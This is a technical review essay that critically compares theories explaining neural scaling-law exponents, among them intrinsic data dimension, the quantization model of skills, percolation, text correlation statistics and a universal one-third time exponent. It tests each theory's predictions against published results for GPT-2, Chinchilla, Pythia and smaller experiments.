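*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) generates artificial data from M hidden features whose variances follow a power law with exponent 1 + α, and fits a linear model to random combinations of the features. When M is much larger than both the training set and the model, the test loss falls with exponent α, which was already set by the choice of variances.

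They then measured the intrinsic dimension of the data from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the data set grows. The dimension depended on α but not on M, the number of hidden features. The line they drew through their simulations corresponds to d = 12/α, so with α = 1 the data have about 12 dimensions by this measure.

In this model, the spectrum determines both the loss exponent and the dimension. The two are inversely related, as Sharma and Kaplan predict, but neither explains the other. The constant relating them is 12 instead of 4, so 4/d would give an exponent of 0.33 when the true exponent is 1. This doesn't contradict their prediction, because the model doesn't approximate functions by linear pieces and the inequality still holds. But since the spectrum alone can produce a correlation between d and 1/α, that correlation is weak evidence for the argument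 about cells, and the factor of 4 is the more distinctive prediction.

Maloney and colleagues also explain why it matters where one measures d. If an image's label depends only on whether its first pixel is on, a trained network can ignore the other pixels, and its features may have about one dimension however complicated the images are. Their model avoids this problem because its features are random and its labels depend on every hidden feature.

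### A theory for transformers

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) prove bounds for transformers on low-dimensional data. They assume less smoothness than the 4/d argument, so their exponents are lower, at 2/d for model size and 2/(2 + d) for training data.

Distances between texts can't be measured directly, so the paper uses the final-layer vectors that a trained 125-million-parameter model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words). The predicted data exponents for web text, database code and simple synthetic stories were within 0.02 of the observed ones. But all three observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, so guessing 0.125 every time would have missed by at most 0.025. It is more encouraging that the stories had both the lowest estimated dimension and the highest exponent, although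 three data sets are very few.

The theory was less accurate for model size. Havrilla and Liao describe these predictions as too low, but their estimate of 15.6 dimensions for web text gives a predicted exponent of 2/d = 0.13, well above the 0.076 reported for GPT-2.

The theory can also be tested without a value for d. Both exponents depend on d, so each can be calculated from the other. The table shows these calculations for the published exponents of GPT-2 and Chinchilla, a later language model.

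| Model | Exponent | Predicted from the other exponent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Training data | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| GPT-2 | Model size | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Chinchilla | Training data | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla | Model size | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Havrilla and Liao list 0.33 for the last prediction, which would be nearly perfect, but their formula gives 0.39. The GPT-2 figures are a bigger problem because no value of d can produce them. The predicted data exponent, 2/(2 + d), is always smaller than the other exponent, 2/d, but for GPT-2 the data exponent is larger. Sharma and Kaplan note that data exponents were slightly larger in almost all the cases they knew of.

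Most of the theory's predictions for the three data sets were slightly higher than the measured exponents, which lower bounds shouldn't be. This counts against the reply that the theory gives only lower bounds, which the two exponents may exceed by different amounts.

### How much the estimates can vary

Two studies measured the dimension of final-layer vectors in GPT-style models of about 120 million parameters. Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 dimensions, and Havrilla and Liao found about 16. They used different estimators, but the choice of tokens probably explains more of the difference. Sharma and Kaplan took one token from each of 10,000 texts, while Havrilla and Liao took 32 from each document. The vectors for tokens from a single passage have only about seven dimensions, so including many from the same document should lower the estimate.

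Here are the model-size exponents that these measurements would predict. The observed value for GPT-2 is 0.076.

| Where d was measured | d | 4/d | 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, one token per text | 90 or more | 0.044 or less | 0.022 or less |
| First attention layer | 50–80 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.025–0.04 |
| Final layer, 32 tokens per document | 15.6 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Single passage | 7 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

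This is more than enough freedom to produce agreement. The formula 4/d even matches the exponent of the loss curve if d is measured in the first attention layer. Sharma and Kaplan noticed this but did not use that layer, because only the final layer contains everything relevant to predicting the next token. Choosing a layer because it agreed with the loss curve would have made the fit circular.

The estimated dimension also depends on smaller choices, such as which model is used to measure it. In Havrilla and Liao's measurements on one large text collection, the estimate rose from 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with one about 30 times larger. That lowers the predicted data exponent from 0.114 to 0.091, a change larger than their reported margin of 0.02. They call the estimates fairly stable, which is reasonable for the dimension but less so for the predicted exponent. Using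 more neighbours tends to lower the estimate, and changing the number of sampled points can raise or lower it.

The choice of estimator can also change the pattern of results. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that language-model states had 20–25 dimensions in every condition when estimated by maximum likelihood, but that counts of principal components differed substantially between subjects and model sizes.

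None of this seriously weakens the teacher-student results, where the dimensions are low, the experimenters know the number of inputs, and different neighbour counts give similar estimates.

Some tasks may have no dimension to measure. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies modular addition, the usual task in grokking experiments. The exact solution places the numbers at regular positions related by rotations, and these positions are not a sample from a continuous surface. Their intrinsic dimension is undefined, but the estimators return a plausible number once the positions are slightly perturbed. The fitted scaling exponent also changed by about half between problem sizes, which the usual derivation does not explain.

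### Reading the dimension off the exponent

Some recent work uses the formula in reverse to infer the data's dimension from the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) converts published exponents into dimensions using d = 2/α. It gets a lower dimension for mathematics than for language and presents this as consistent with the theory. But the dimensions are calculated from the exponents, so the comparison shows only that loss falls faster for mathematics. The paper does warn that the dimensions are order-of-magnitude estimates and that insufficient training can distort them. *DIVER-1* (2025), a study of models for recordings from inside the brain, similarly treats a fitted data exponent as informative about the signals' dimension.

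The dimension inferred from the exponent also depends on how one fits the loss curve. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, discuss the effect of including a floor, the part of the loss that remains however large the model gets. Fits without a floor give language exponents of 0.05–0.10, while fits with one give about 1/3. By the 4/d relation, exponents of 0.05–0.10 imply 40–80 dimensions, and an exponent of 1/3 implies about 12.

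Suppose the loss is 0.01 + 0.99 × N^(−1/3). Someone who ignores the 0.01 floor and measures the local slope would get an exponent of 0.17 at N = 1 million and 0.03 at N = 1 billion. The implied dimension would rise from 24 to 133, although the data hadn't changed.

Succi and colleagues add that for rough functions, such as the velocity of a turbulent fluid, the exponent drops to about 4h/d, where h measures smoothness and is 1/3 in the classic theory of turbulence. Nobody knows the right h for language, so one could choose h to account for a threefold mismatch between α and d. Succi and colleagues also conclude that any data set with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. This treats the relation between exponent and dimension as an equality, but they introduce it as a lower bound, which can't rule out a higher exponent.

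## Scaling exponents explained by how often skills are needed

A power law can also arise if a network learns many separate skills and needs some of them far more often than others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills quanta. A skill might be continuing a sequence of numbers or recalling a particular fact. They assume that a network has either learned a skill or hasn't, that it learns the most used skills first, and that the k-th most used skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where the constant a is the theory's key quantity.

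Suppose each prediction depends on a single skill, and lacking that skill always adds the same amount to the loss. A network with the n most common skills then has an excess loss (the loss above what no model could remove) proportional to the share of predictions that need a rarer skill. Adding up k^(−(1+a)) over every k above n gives roughly n^(−a)/a, so the excess loss falls as n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and

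excess loss ∝ N^(−a)

The scaling exponent α should therefore equal a. If a = 1, for example, the ten most common skills cover about 94% of predictions and the hundred most common cover about 99.4%, so a network ten times larger has roughly a tenth of the excess loss.

Data works in a similar way. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from D examples grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for data is a/(1+a).

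### Skill frequencies inferred from the loss

To apply this to language, we need a value for a. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found a scaling exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the curve. If the theory is right, a is also 0.083, and how often a skill is needed is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.083.

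So far this is circular, because any positive scaling exponent would have given some power for how often skills are needed. Calculating the dimension of the data from GPT's exponent is circular in the same way.

One of the quantization model's predictions doesn't require a value for a. If the size exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(1 + α). Havrilla and Liao's theory implies the same relation. GPT-2's exponents don't fit it, but this counts equally against both theories and so can't show which is better. Michaud and colleagues looked at exponents from a range of studies and concluded that they were "too messy" to settle the matter.

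### Counting skills with gradients

Michaud and colleagues then tried to measure the skills directly. They used gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss for one prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly, and used a clustering algorithm to group those with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. One, for instance, consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The paper then ranked the groups by size to see how quickly size fell with rank.

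The algorithm requires the number of groups as an input, and nobody knows the right number. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted group size against rank for many choices of that number and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. Group size fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24, compared with the expected −1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two exponents compatible.

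This measurement is independent because it doesn't use the losses of the larger models, but it is far too imprecise. The scaling exponent is the power minus 1, so for a power of 1.083, an error of 0.2 is more than twice as large as the exponent itself. The table shows what the expected power, the measured power and the two ends of the measured range would mean for larger models.

| Power for skill use | Scaling exponent | Fall in excess loss for a tenfold larger model | Increase in size that halves the excess loss |
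|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 9% | 30 million times |
| 1.083 (expected) | 0.083 | 17% | 4,200 times |
| 1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | 42% | 18 times |
| 1.44 | 0.44 | 64% | 5 times |

With an error of 0.2, any measured power between about 0.88 and 1.28 would have agreed with the expected one. The check could have failed, since a power of 0.5 or 2 would have counted against the theory. But a power of 1.4 might not have counted against it, because an error of "at least 0.2" has no upper limit.

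A power near 1 was also likely whether or not the theory is true. Word frequencies in natural language fall with rank as a power of about 1 (Zipf's law). Most of the groups each contained predictions of a single token, so their sizes probably partly reflect how common those tokens are. The theory needs a power above 1. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that at exactly 1, the theory gives a scaling exponent of zero, meaning larger models wouldn't improve.

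Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial task where they had set the power to 1.4, and it returned about 1.1. If it underestimates the power for language by as much, the true value is about 1.5 and the scaling exponent should be about 0.5, so correcting for the error would make the agreement worse.

The measured power of 1.24 is closer to the 1.34 implied by Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34 than to the 1.083 implied by an exponent of 0.083. Chinchilla is a different family of models trained on different data, but its exponent comes from a fit that subtracts a floor from the loss, as the theory requires. A check that both exponents pass can't determine whether making a model ten times larger cuts excess loss by 17% or 54%.

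The sample is also limited to tokens that the smallest model already predicts well, but the scaling exponent depends on rarer skills that only larger models learn. To explain the exponent from this sample, we have to assume that the same power law holds for the rarer skills.

The assumption that networks learn each skill all at once is hard to test in language too. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly between one model size and the next, like the jumps in task scores that people call emergent, but for most it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens with sudden drops depend on one skill and the rest on many. This explanation fits any curve unless someone first counts the skills each token depends on. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size, and that a smooth process might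 be a simpler explanation.

### Tasks with known frequencies

An experimenter can set the value of a directly in an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues built one from 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits specify which subtask to do. They chose the subtasks' frequencies so that a was 0.4.

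As the theory describes, the networks learned each subtask suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents agreed less well. For the number of training steps, the theory gives a/(1 + a), or 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time than expected, because learning time grew only as the 0.81 power of 1/frequency, while the theory assumes a power of 1. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction to about 0.35, which still leaves most of the gap. The list of subtasks also ends at 500, which makes the loss fall faster than with an endless list.

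*Physics of Skill Learning* says that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. For Pythia, however, the theory overestimates it, predicting 0.077 from an a of 0.083, while Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, made a cleaner comparison for how loss scales with the amount of data. Their network only has to copy its input, one of 1,000 tokens, so each token is a separate skill. They set the token frequencies to follow five different power laws and measured how fast the loss fell with more training data.

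| a, set by the experimenters | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The predictions contain no fitted constant and the average error is only 0.015, but it is less clear that the theory's mechanism produced this agreement. In the derivation, loss remains because some tokens never appear in the training data. But with a = 0.3 and 100,000 examples, the largest data set Zou and colleagues used, even the rarest of the 1,000 tokens should appear three or four times. Missing tokens alone would then leave almost no loss, and the curve would fall much faster than a power of 0.231. They also trained for ten passes through the data whatever its size, so larger data sets came with more training steps, which probably account for some of the measured improvement.

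Their prediction for training steps needs an extra constant, β, which describes how strongly training favours frequent tokens. The predicted exponent is a/(1 + a) divided by β. They estimated β at 2.03 from how fast the network learned new tokens when a was 0.5. They then calculated β from the measured loss exponents, got values from 1.65 to 2.49, and described these as consistent with 2. This calculation is circular, but keeping β at 2.03 turns it into a test. The predicted exponent then rises from 0.11 to 0.26 as a goes from 0.3 to 1.1, while the measured one rises only from 0.14 to 0.21.

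Model size has its own constant, γ, because the number of tokens learned grew only as the 0.53 power of the network's width. This makes the size exponent γ × a instead of a. For language, a γ of 0.35 would reconcile the exponent of 0.24 from the gradients with the 0.083 from the loss curve. But choosing γ to make them agree would make the fit circular again, so someone would need to measure γ without using the loss curve.

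Even a perfect result on such tasks would confirm only the derivation, because the experimenters built the data out of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. Those are the assumptions in doubt for language. The tests show roughly what a network does with such data, but not whether text has the same structure or what its value of a would be.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a formula from the quantization model on real text. They trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, with repeated passes through the data, and compared several formulas for the loss. The quantization model's formula predicted held-out results less accurately than their own formula, SoftQ, both on their data and on another group's. SoftQ also starts from the idea of skills, but it combines the limits from model size and data more gradually.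 These results support the shape of SoftQ's curve, but its constants come from measured losses, so they don't independently measure how often skills are needed.

### Positions in board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did measure the two exponents independently of each other. AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They counted how often each position came up in four games and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.75 and 1.05. They got the scaling exponent from how playing strength grew with network size.

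However, the positions are only a stand-in for skills, as Neumann and Gros acknowledge, and playing strength isn't the same as loss. The stand-in also fails if we put it straight into the formula, because subtracting 1 from these powers gives mostly negative numbers and at most 0.05, even though larger networks clearly played better over a wide range of sizes.

They varied how much randomness trained networks used when choosing moves in Connect Four, rather than relying on that calculation. This changed how often different positions came up. The frequency and scaling exponents changed together, but along a curve, whereas the theory predicts a straight line. The chance of playing a best move stayed constant over the range they used, so worse play doesn't seem to explain the change. The experiment shows that the mix of positions affects the measured scaling. Because the networks had already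 finished learning, it doesn't test whether the frequency of skills during training determines what a larger network learns.

The losses on individual positions are better evidence about the order of learning. The networks did better on common positions than on rare ones, even though a conventional search program takes longer to solve the common ones. But the loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer, without the sharp step between learned and unlearned skills that the theory assumes. In another game, Oware, larger networks did worse than smaller ones on early positions. The theory can't explain this, because it implies that a larger network should keep the common skills and add rarer ones.

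### Deriving the frequencies

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive a instead of measuring it. The paper models every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of linked points corresponds to a skill. Brill assumes that the links are random, which allows the use of percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters.

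As the share of linked neighbours rises, one giant cluster starts to form at a critical point. At this point, in any grid with at least six dimensions, a cluster's size is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so a is 1. The clusters also have an intrinsic dimension of 4. Both numbers come from percolation theory, so nobody can adjust them to match a loss curve.

With a = 1, the exponent should be 1 for model size and 0.5 for data, as long as the network can approximate each cluster's function efficiently enough. Brill compares these values with a reanalysis of Chinchilla, which gives 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. The reanalysis figures are also a problem for the original theory, in which a size exponent of 0.35 should go with a data exponent of about 0.26.

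Brill's prediction for model size depends on how one counts a model's capacity. The derivation counts independent degrees of freedom. If these grow with the network's width instead of its number of parameters, the predicted exponent is 0.387, close to the observed 0.35. Brill leaves open which conversion is right, and choosing width because it gives an exponent close to the observed one would be circular.

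The predicted exponent for data, 0.5, needs no such conversion and is well above 0.37. Brill suggests that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, which treats 0.5 as a limit that real models may not reach. On that reading, a low exponent can't refute the theory. The derived power of 2 for skill use is also far from the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured, even allowing for an error several times larger than 0.2.

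Brill tested the derivation on simulated clusters, using a method that predicts each value from the nearest known point. The loss followed the predicted curves across 50 sets of simulations. The theory gave the exponents, but Brill also fitted a scale factor, between 1 and about 20, to each cluster's own loss curve.

The share of linked neighbours remains a free parameter. Well above the critical point, a single cluster dominates, and the theory reduces to Sharma and Kaplan's explanation based on the dimension of the data. Brill argues that real data sets are probably near the critical point because people choose data from which a model can learn something useful with reasonable resources. This is plausible, but Brill doesn't measure it and leaves the search for such clusters in real data to future work.

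## Scaling exponents computed from the statistics of text

Counting which words occur near each other is much easier than counting skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to help calculate how fast a language model's loss falls with more training text. The theory covers the case where the amount of text is the only limit on performance, so a larger model or longer training wouldn't help.

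A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, which are its context. Distant tokens give weaker clues than recent ones, and it takes more text to tell a weak clue from a coincidence. More training text therefore lets the model use a longer context.

To turn this into an exponent, take any two tokens, such as "doctor" and "hospital". Compare how often the second comes exactly n places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. Doing this for every pair gives a large table of correlations. The strongest pattern in the table (its largest singular value) gets weaker with distance, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces patterns of a size proportional to 1/√P. The real pattern stands out from these at distances up to about

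n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is the uncertainty that remains about the next token when you know the previous n. This is the conditional entropy, the lowest average loss that any model can reach with that much context. Suppose it falls towards its final value as n^(−γ). A model that can use n* tokens then has an excess loss proportional to (n*)^(−γ), so

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In TinyStories β is 0.88, so ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times longer. Since γ is 0.325, the longer context should cut the excess loss by 35%.

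| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Exponent of trained models (95% interval, first eight points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173–0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147–0.161 |

### How well the prediction matches

For the last column, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each corpus, with several limits on how much context a model could read. They took the lowest loss for each amount of text and fitted an exponent to the first few points of the curve. They left out later points because the prediction should fail once the usable context approaches the limit.

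They report that the fitted range overlaps with the predicted one on WikiText even when the fit uses all eight points, and on TinyStories when it uses up to ten of the twelve. The intervals they list for TinyStories still overlap slightly at 11 and 12 points. But the fitted exponent drops from about 0.186 with five points to 0.162 with twelve, so the result depends on where one stops. One could use the correlations to find when the usable context reaches the limit, and so choose the stopping point without looking at the losses.

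The theory predicts exponents of about the right size without anyone having adjusted a constant to match them; it could have given 0.05 or 0.5. It is less clear whether the theory predicts the difference between corpora. The ± figures are single standard errors, almost entirely due to β. The range within two standard errors of the WikiText prediction is 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the TinyStories prediction. The exponents fitted to all the points hardly differ, at 0.162 and 0.154.

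A more detailed test uses the separate loss curve for each context length n. If we multiply each loss by n^γ and divide the amount of text by n^(2β), the curves for all n should coincide, and to a good approximation they do. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because γ is computed from the right-hand ends of the same curves and multiplying by n^γ must therefore line up those ends. Dividing by n^(2β) does test the prediction, because β is computed from token counts rather than from the loss curves.

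One network, based on LLaMA, a newer transformer design from Meta, didn't clearly pass this test. Its TinyStories curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, nearly four standard errors below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, but the model's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. The theory uses the same β to align the curves and to predict the exponent, so it doesn't explain this mismatch. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this for future work.

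### Whether γ is independent

Cagnetta and colleagues say their approach has "no free parameters that need to be fitted". That is fair in the sense that they tune nothing to match the scaling exponent. β is also a good example of an independent measurement, since anyone can compute it from the raw text.

γ is different. To measure it, they trained language models on the corpus, recorded the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context, and fitted a power law to the results for the model with the most training text. Both γ and the outcome therefore come from one grid of losses. γ describes how the loss changes with context when the amount of text is fixed, and the scaling exponent describes how it changes with the amount of text. Neither slope determines the other, so the fit isn't circular. But the method can't yet forecast much, because you need the best-trained model to get γ, and by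 then you have most of the loss curve. A stricter version would take γ from models trained on a small part of the corpus and predict the rest of the curve.

A trained model's loss can also never be below the conditional entropy, and the gap is usually largest for long contexts, which makes γ look too small. Cagnetta and colleagues respond that very different models give similar values of γ. They compared two versions of GPT-2, LLaMA, Mamba (a network without attention) and infini-gram, which has no neural network and predicts from counts of matching sequences. This is good evidence that γ mostly describes the text, but it can't rule out an error common to all the models, such as one caused by having too little text to learn from.

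The exponents also depend on the range used to fit them. For TinyStories, γ comes from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens and β from distances of 1 to 200. For WikiText, γ comes from the first three points of the entropy curve because only those had clearly settled. The WikiText correlations fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 and at another beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate because the usable context stayed within that range, and they cite the loss curves as a sign of this. The choice is sensible, but it lets the outcome influence β indirectly.

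### Measuring γ without training on the corpus

Direct counting soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. Cagnetta and colleagues' vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million pairs and 550 billion triples, far more than either corpus could cover. Counts could therefore give little more than the first point or two of the entropy curve.

People can estimate the uncertainty instead. As Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) recount in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Claude Shannon asked volunteers in 1951 to guess the next letter of a text, and their uncertainty kept falling as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit a power law with γ = 0.5. Compression software can also be used to estimate the uncertainty, since more predictable text takes up less space when compressed. One such study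 implies a γ of only 0.05 or 0.06, though the estimate required assuming that the uncertainty eventually falls to zero. With the WikiText value of β, these estimates would predict scaling exponents from about 0.03 to 0.27.

Cagnetta and colleagues compare their γ with a compression estimate of 0.23, which is close but measures a different quantity. As Lufkin and colleagues point out, the compression study tracked how a compressor with a short, fixed context improved as it saw more data.

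Lufkin and colleagues' own method uses models already trained by others. They measured how much better Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 models predict a passage when the preceding context doubles. Subtracting the two losses cancels the unknown floor, which is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context. The improvement shrank as a power of the context length over three orders of magnitude, in both old books and scientific documents. This gave exponents of 0.27–0.38, and a related measure gave 0.34–0.44.

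These values are close to Cagnetta and colleagues' γ, which is encouraging given that the two corpora are new. But they depend on the model. For books, the first method gave 0.29 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.36 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that a model trained on other text may not reach the corpus's true conditional entropy.

Deriving γ from a theory of language would be better still. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the decay of uncertainty using random grammars, and its curve fits many measurements well. But the losses of Qwen and Llama were still falling at context lengths where the theoretical curve had nearly levelled off.

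### Learning within the usable context

The formula also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its usable context well. If its errors there fall as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). A defender of the theory could therefore blame an unexpectedly low exponent on slow learning unless someone had measured δ.

Cagnetta and colleagues did measure it, for TinyStories and contexts of up to 12 tokens, and every δ was above 0.185. The comparison somewhat favors the theory, because they subtracted a fitted floor from each loss curve to get δ, which raises the exponent, but didn't subtract one when they measured γ.

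They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. An exponent above γ/(2β) might not refute the theory either, since they mention a toy language that convolutional networks learn faster than this framework allows. The prediction is therefore firmest for transformers, where they tested it.

These results are all at small scale. The GPT-2-style models had 98 to 600 million parameters, and even with the largest training set the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. That is enough to include much of grammar, but today's large models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The decay rate of the WikiText correlations already changes at a distance of 32, so the exponent could well change as the usable context grows.

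### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that a loss can follow a power law when the data contain no power laws. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, treated each point as a token, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. In such sequences, correlations fall exponentially with distance, and only the current point helps predict the next one.

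Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still had power-law losses. A power law fitted the loss as a function of the amount of data about 24 times better than an exponential curve, measured by squared error. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on increasingly realistic text: text that preserves only how often one token follows another (bigrams), text generated by small transformers, and real web text.

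| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Longer contexts can't improve predictions of random walks or bigram text, so Cagnetta and colleagues' mechanism doesn't apply to them. The remaining loss comes from errors within the usable context, and the data exponent is δ. Values of 0.55 and 0.75 are well above 0.185, which is consistent with the assumption that models learn short-range patterns quickly.

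The web text result is harder to explain. Real language has all the long-range structure that bigram text lacks, yet the data exponent falls only from 0.55 for bigram text to 0.41 for web text. If web text resembles the other two corpora, the formula predicts an exponent between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of this gap comes from whether the fit includes a floor, or irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues include one, while Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the raw losses on logarithmic axes. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used for the quantization model, including a floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error almost tenfold.

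Another of their fits shows how large the effect can be. For two-layer models of web text, and leaving out the part of the loss due to limited model size, it gives

loss = 2.80 + 20,094 × D^(−0.503)

where D is the number of training tokens. Somebody who ignored the 2.80 and measured the slope of the raw loss would get an exponent of 0.20 at 100 million tokens and 0.09 at a billion. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.141 and 0.185 are slopes of this kind, so it would be wrong to compare them directly with 0.41 or 0.503.

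Their theory can still agree with their own models despite this. If the loss equals the conditional entropy at n*, the raw slope of the loss against the amount of text equals the raw slope of the entropy against context length, divided by 2β. A floor flattens both curves by the same factor if the two slopes come from the same range of losses.

But the floor doesn't explain everything. Lufkin and colleagues' values for γ don't depend on a floor, and combining them with a β of about 0.9 gives scaling exponents of roughly 0.15 to 0.24. Fits to the Chinchilla models give 0.28 to 0.37 when they include a floor. To get 0.37 from a γ of 0.35, β would have to be 0.47, about half of what Cagnetta and colleagues found. Nobody has reported β for the Chinchilla training data, so this is a reason for doubt, not a refutation. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that their exponents depend on which points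 they include in the fit, and that their confidence intervals don't account for this choice.

### An exponent of one third

Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents of today's language models are fixed, and that changes to the data or the architecture alter only the coefficients, the constants that multiply each power law. If they are right, we can't determine a model's exponent by measuring the statistics of its training corpus.

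Their best-known exponent, 1/3, is in the first place about training time. It comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. Language models use a function called softmax to turn logits into probabilities, and softmax can make a prediction nearly certain only if one logit is far above the rest. Let s be the typical spread of the logits. Once s is large, the average loss is roughly proportional to 1/s, and the gradient that pushes s upwards is proportional to 1/s². Training therefore gets slower as s grows. If s increases at a rate of 1/s², then s³ grows steadily with time t, which gives

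s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

This holds only while s is large but still far below the spread needed to match the true probabilities. The derivation assumes no power law in the data, and its exponent contains no fitted constant. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, in good agreement with the derivation.

The scaling of loss with model size has a separate explanation. A network of width m represents each token with m numbers but must represent far more than m features, so the features' representations overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the loss of a small artificial model also fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When weight decay was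 used to suppress superposition, the exponent depended on the frequencies, much as in the quantization model. Even under strong superposition, the exponent rose above 1 if the frequencies fell steeply enough.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a simpler model, which predicts each token only from the one before. In this model, by contrast, the effect of width does depend on how steeply token frequencies fall. The paper's curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text, but the model is far simpler than a transformer.

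*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss falls roughly as one over the number of layers, apparently because most layers make similar small corrections and their errors average out. The number of parameters N is proportional to the depth times the square of the width. If depth and width grow in proportion, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

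The evidence for the width and depth exponents is weaker than for the time exponent. In the Pythia comparison, Liu and Gore fixed both exponents at 1 and fitted three constants to six models, after leaving out the two smallest. They acknowledge that this comparison is less conclusive and get better support from Chinchilla.

A dataset exponent of 1/3 follows only if the model sees each piece of text once, because more text then also means more training steps. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models for 8 to 20 passes through the text, choosing the number that gave the lowest loss. The amount of text was the constraint, rather than training time, so a dataset exponent of 0.14 or 0.19 doesn't contradict a time exponent of 1/3. The two theories do conflict over single-pass training, where Liu and Gore expect a dataset exponent of 1/3 for any corpus.

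Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of text might determine the exponent early in training, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the exponent becomes 1/3 later. This could be right, but it would be circular to assign a model to the early stage because its exponent was low. The time-scaling theory avoids this circularity by putting the boundary at a logit spread of about √(2 ln V) for V possible tokens, if the logits are normally distributed. That is about 4.2 for 8,192 tokens. Anyone with Cagnetta and colleagues' trained models could measure the logit spread to check which side of the boundary the models are on.

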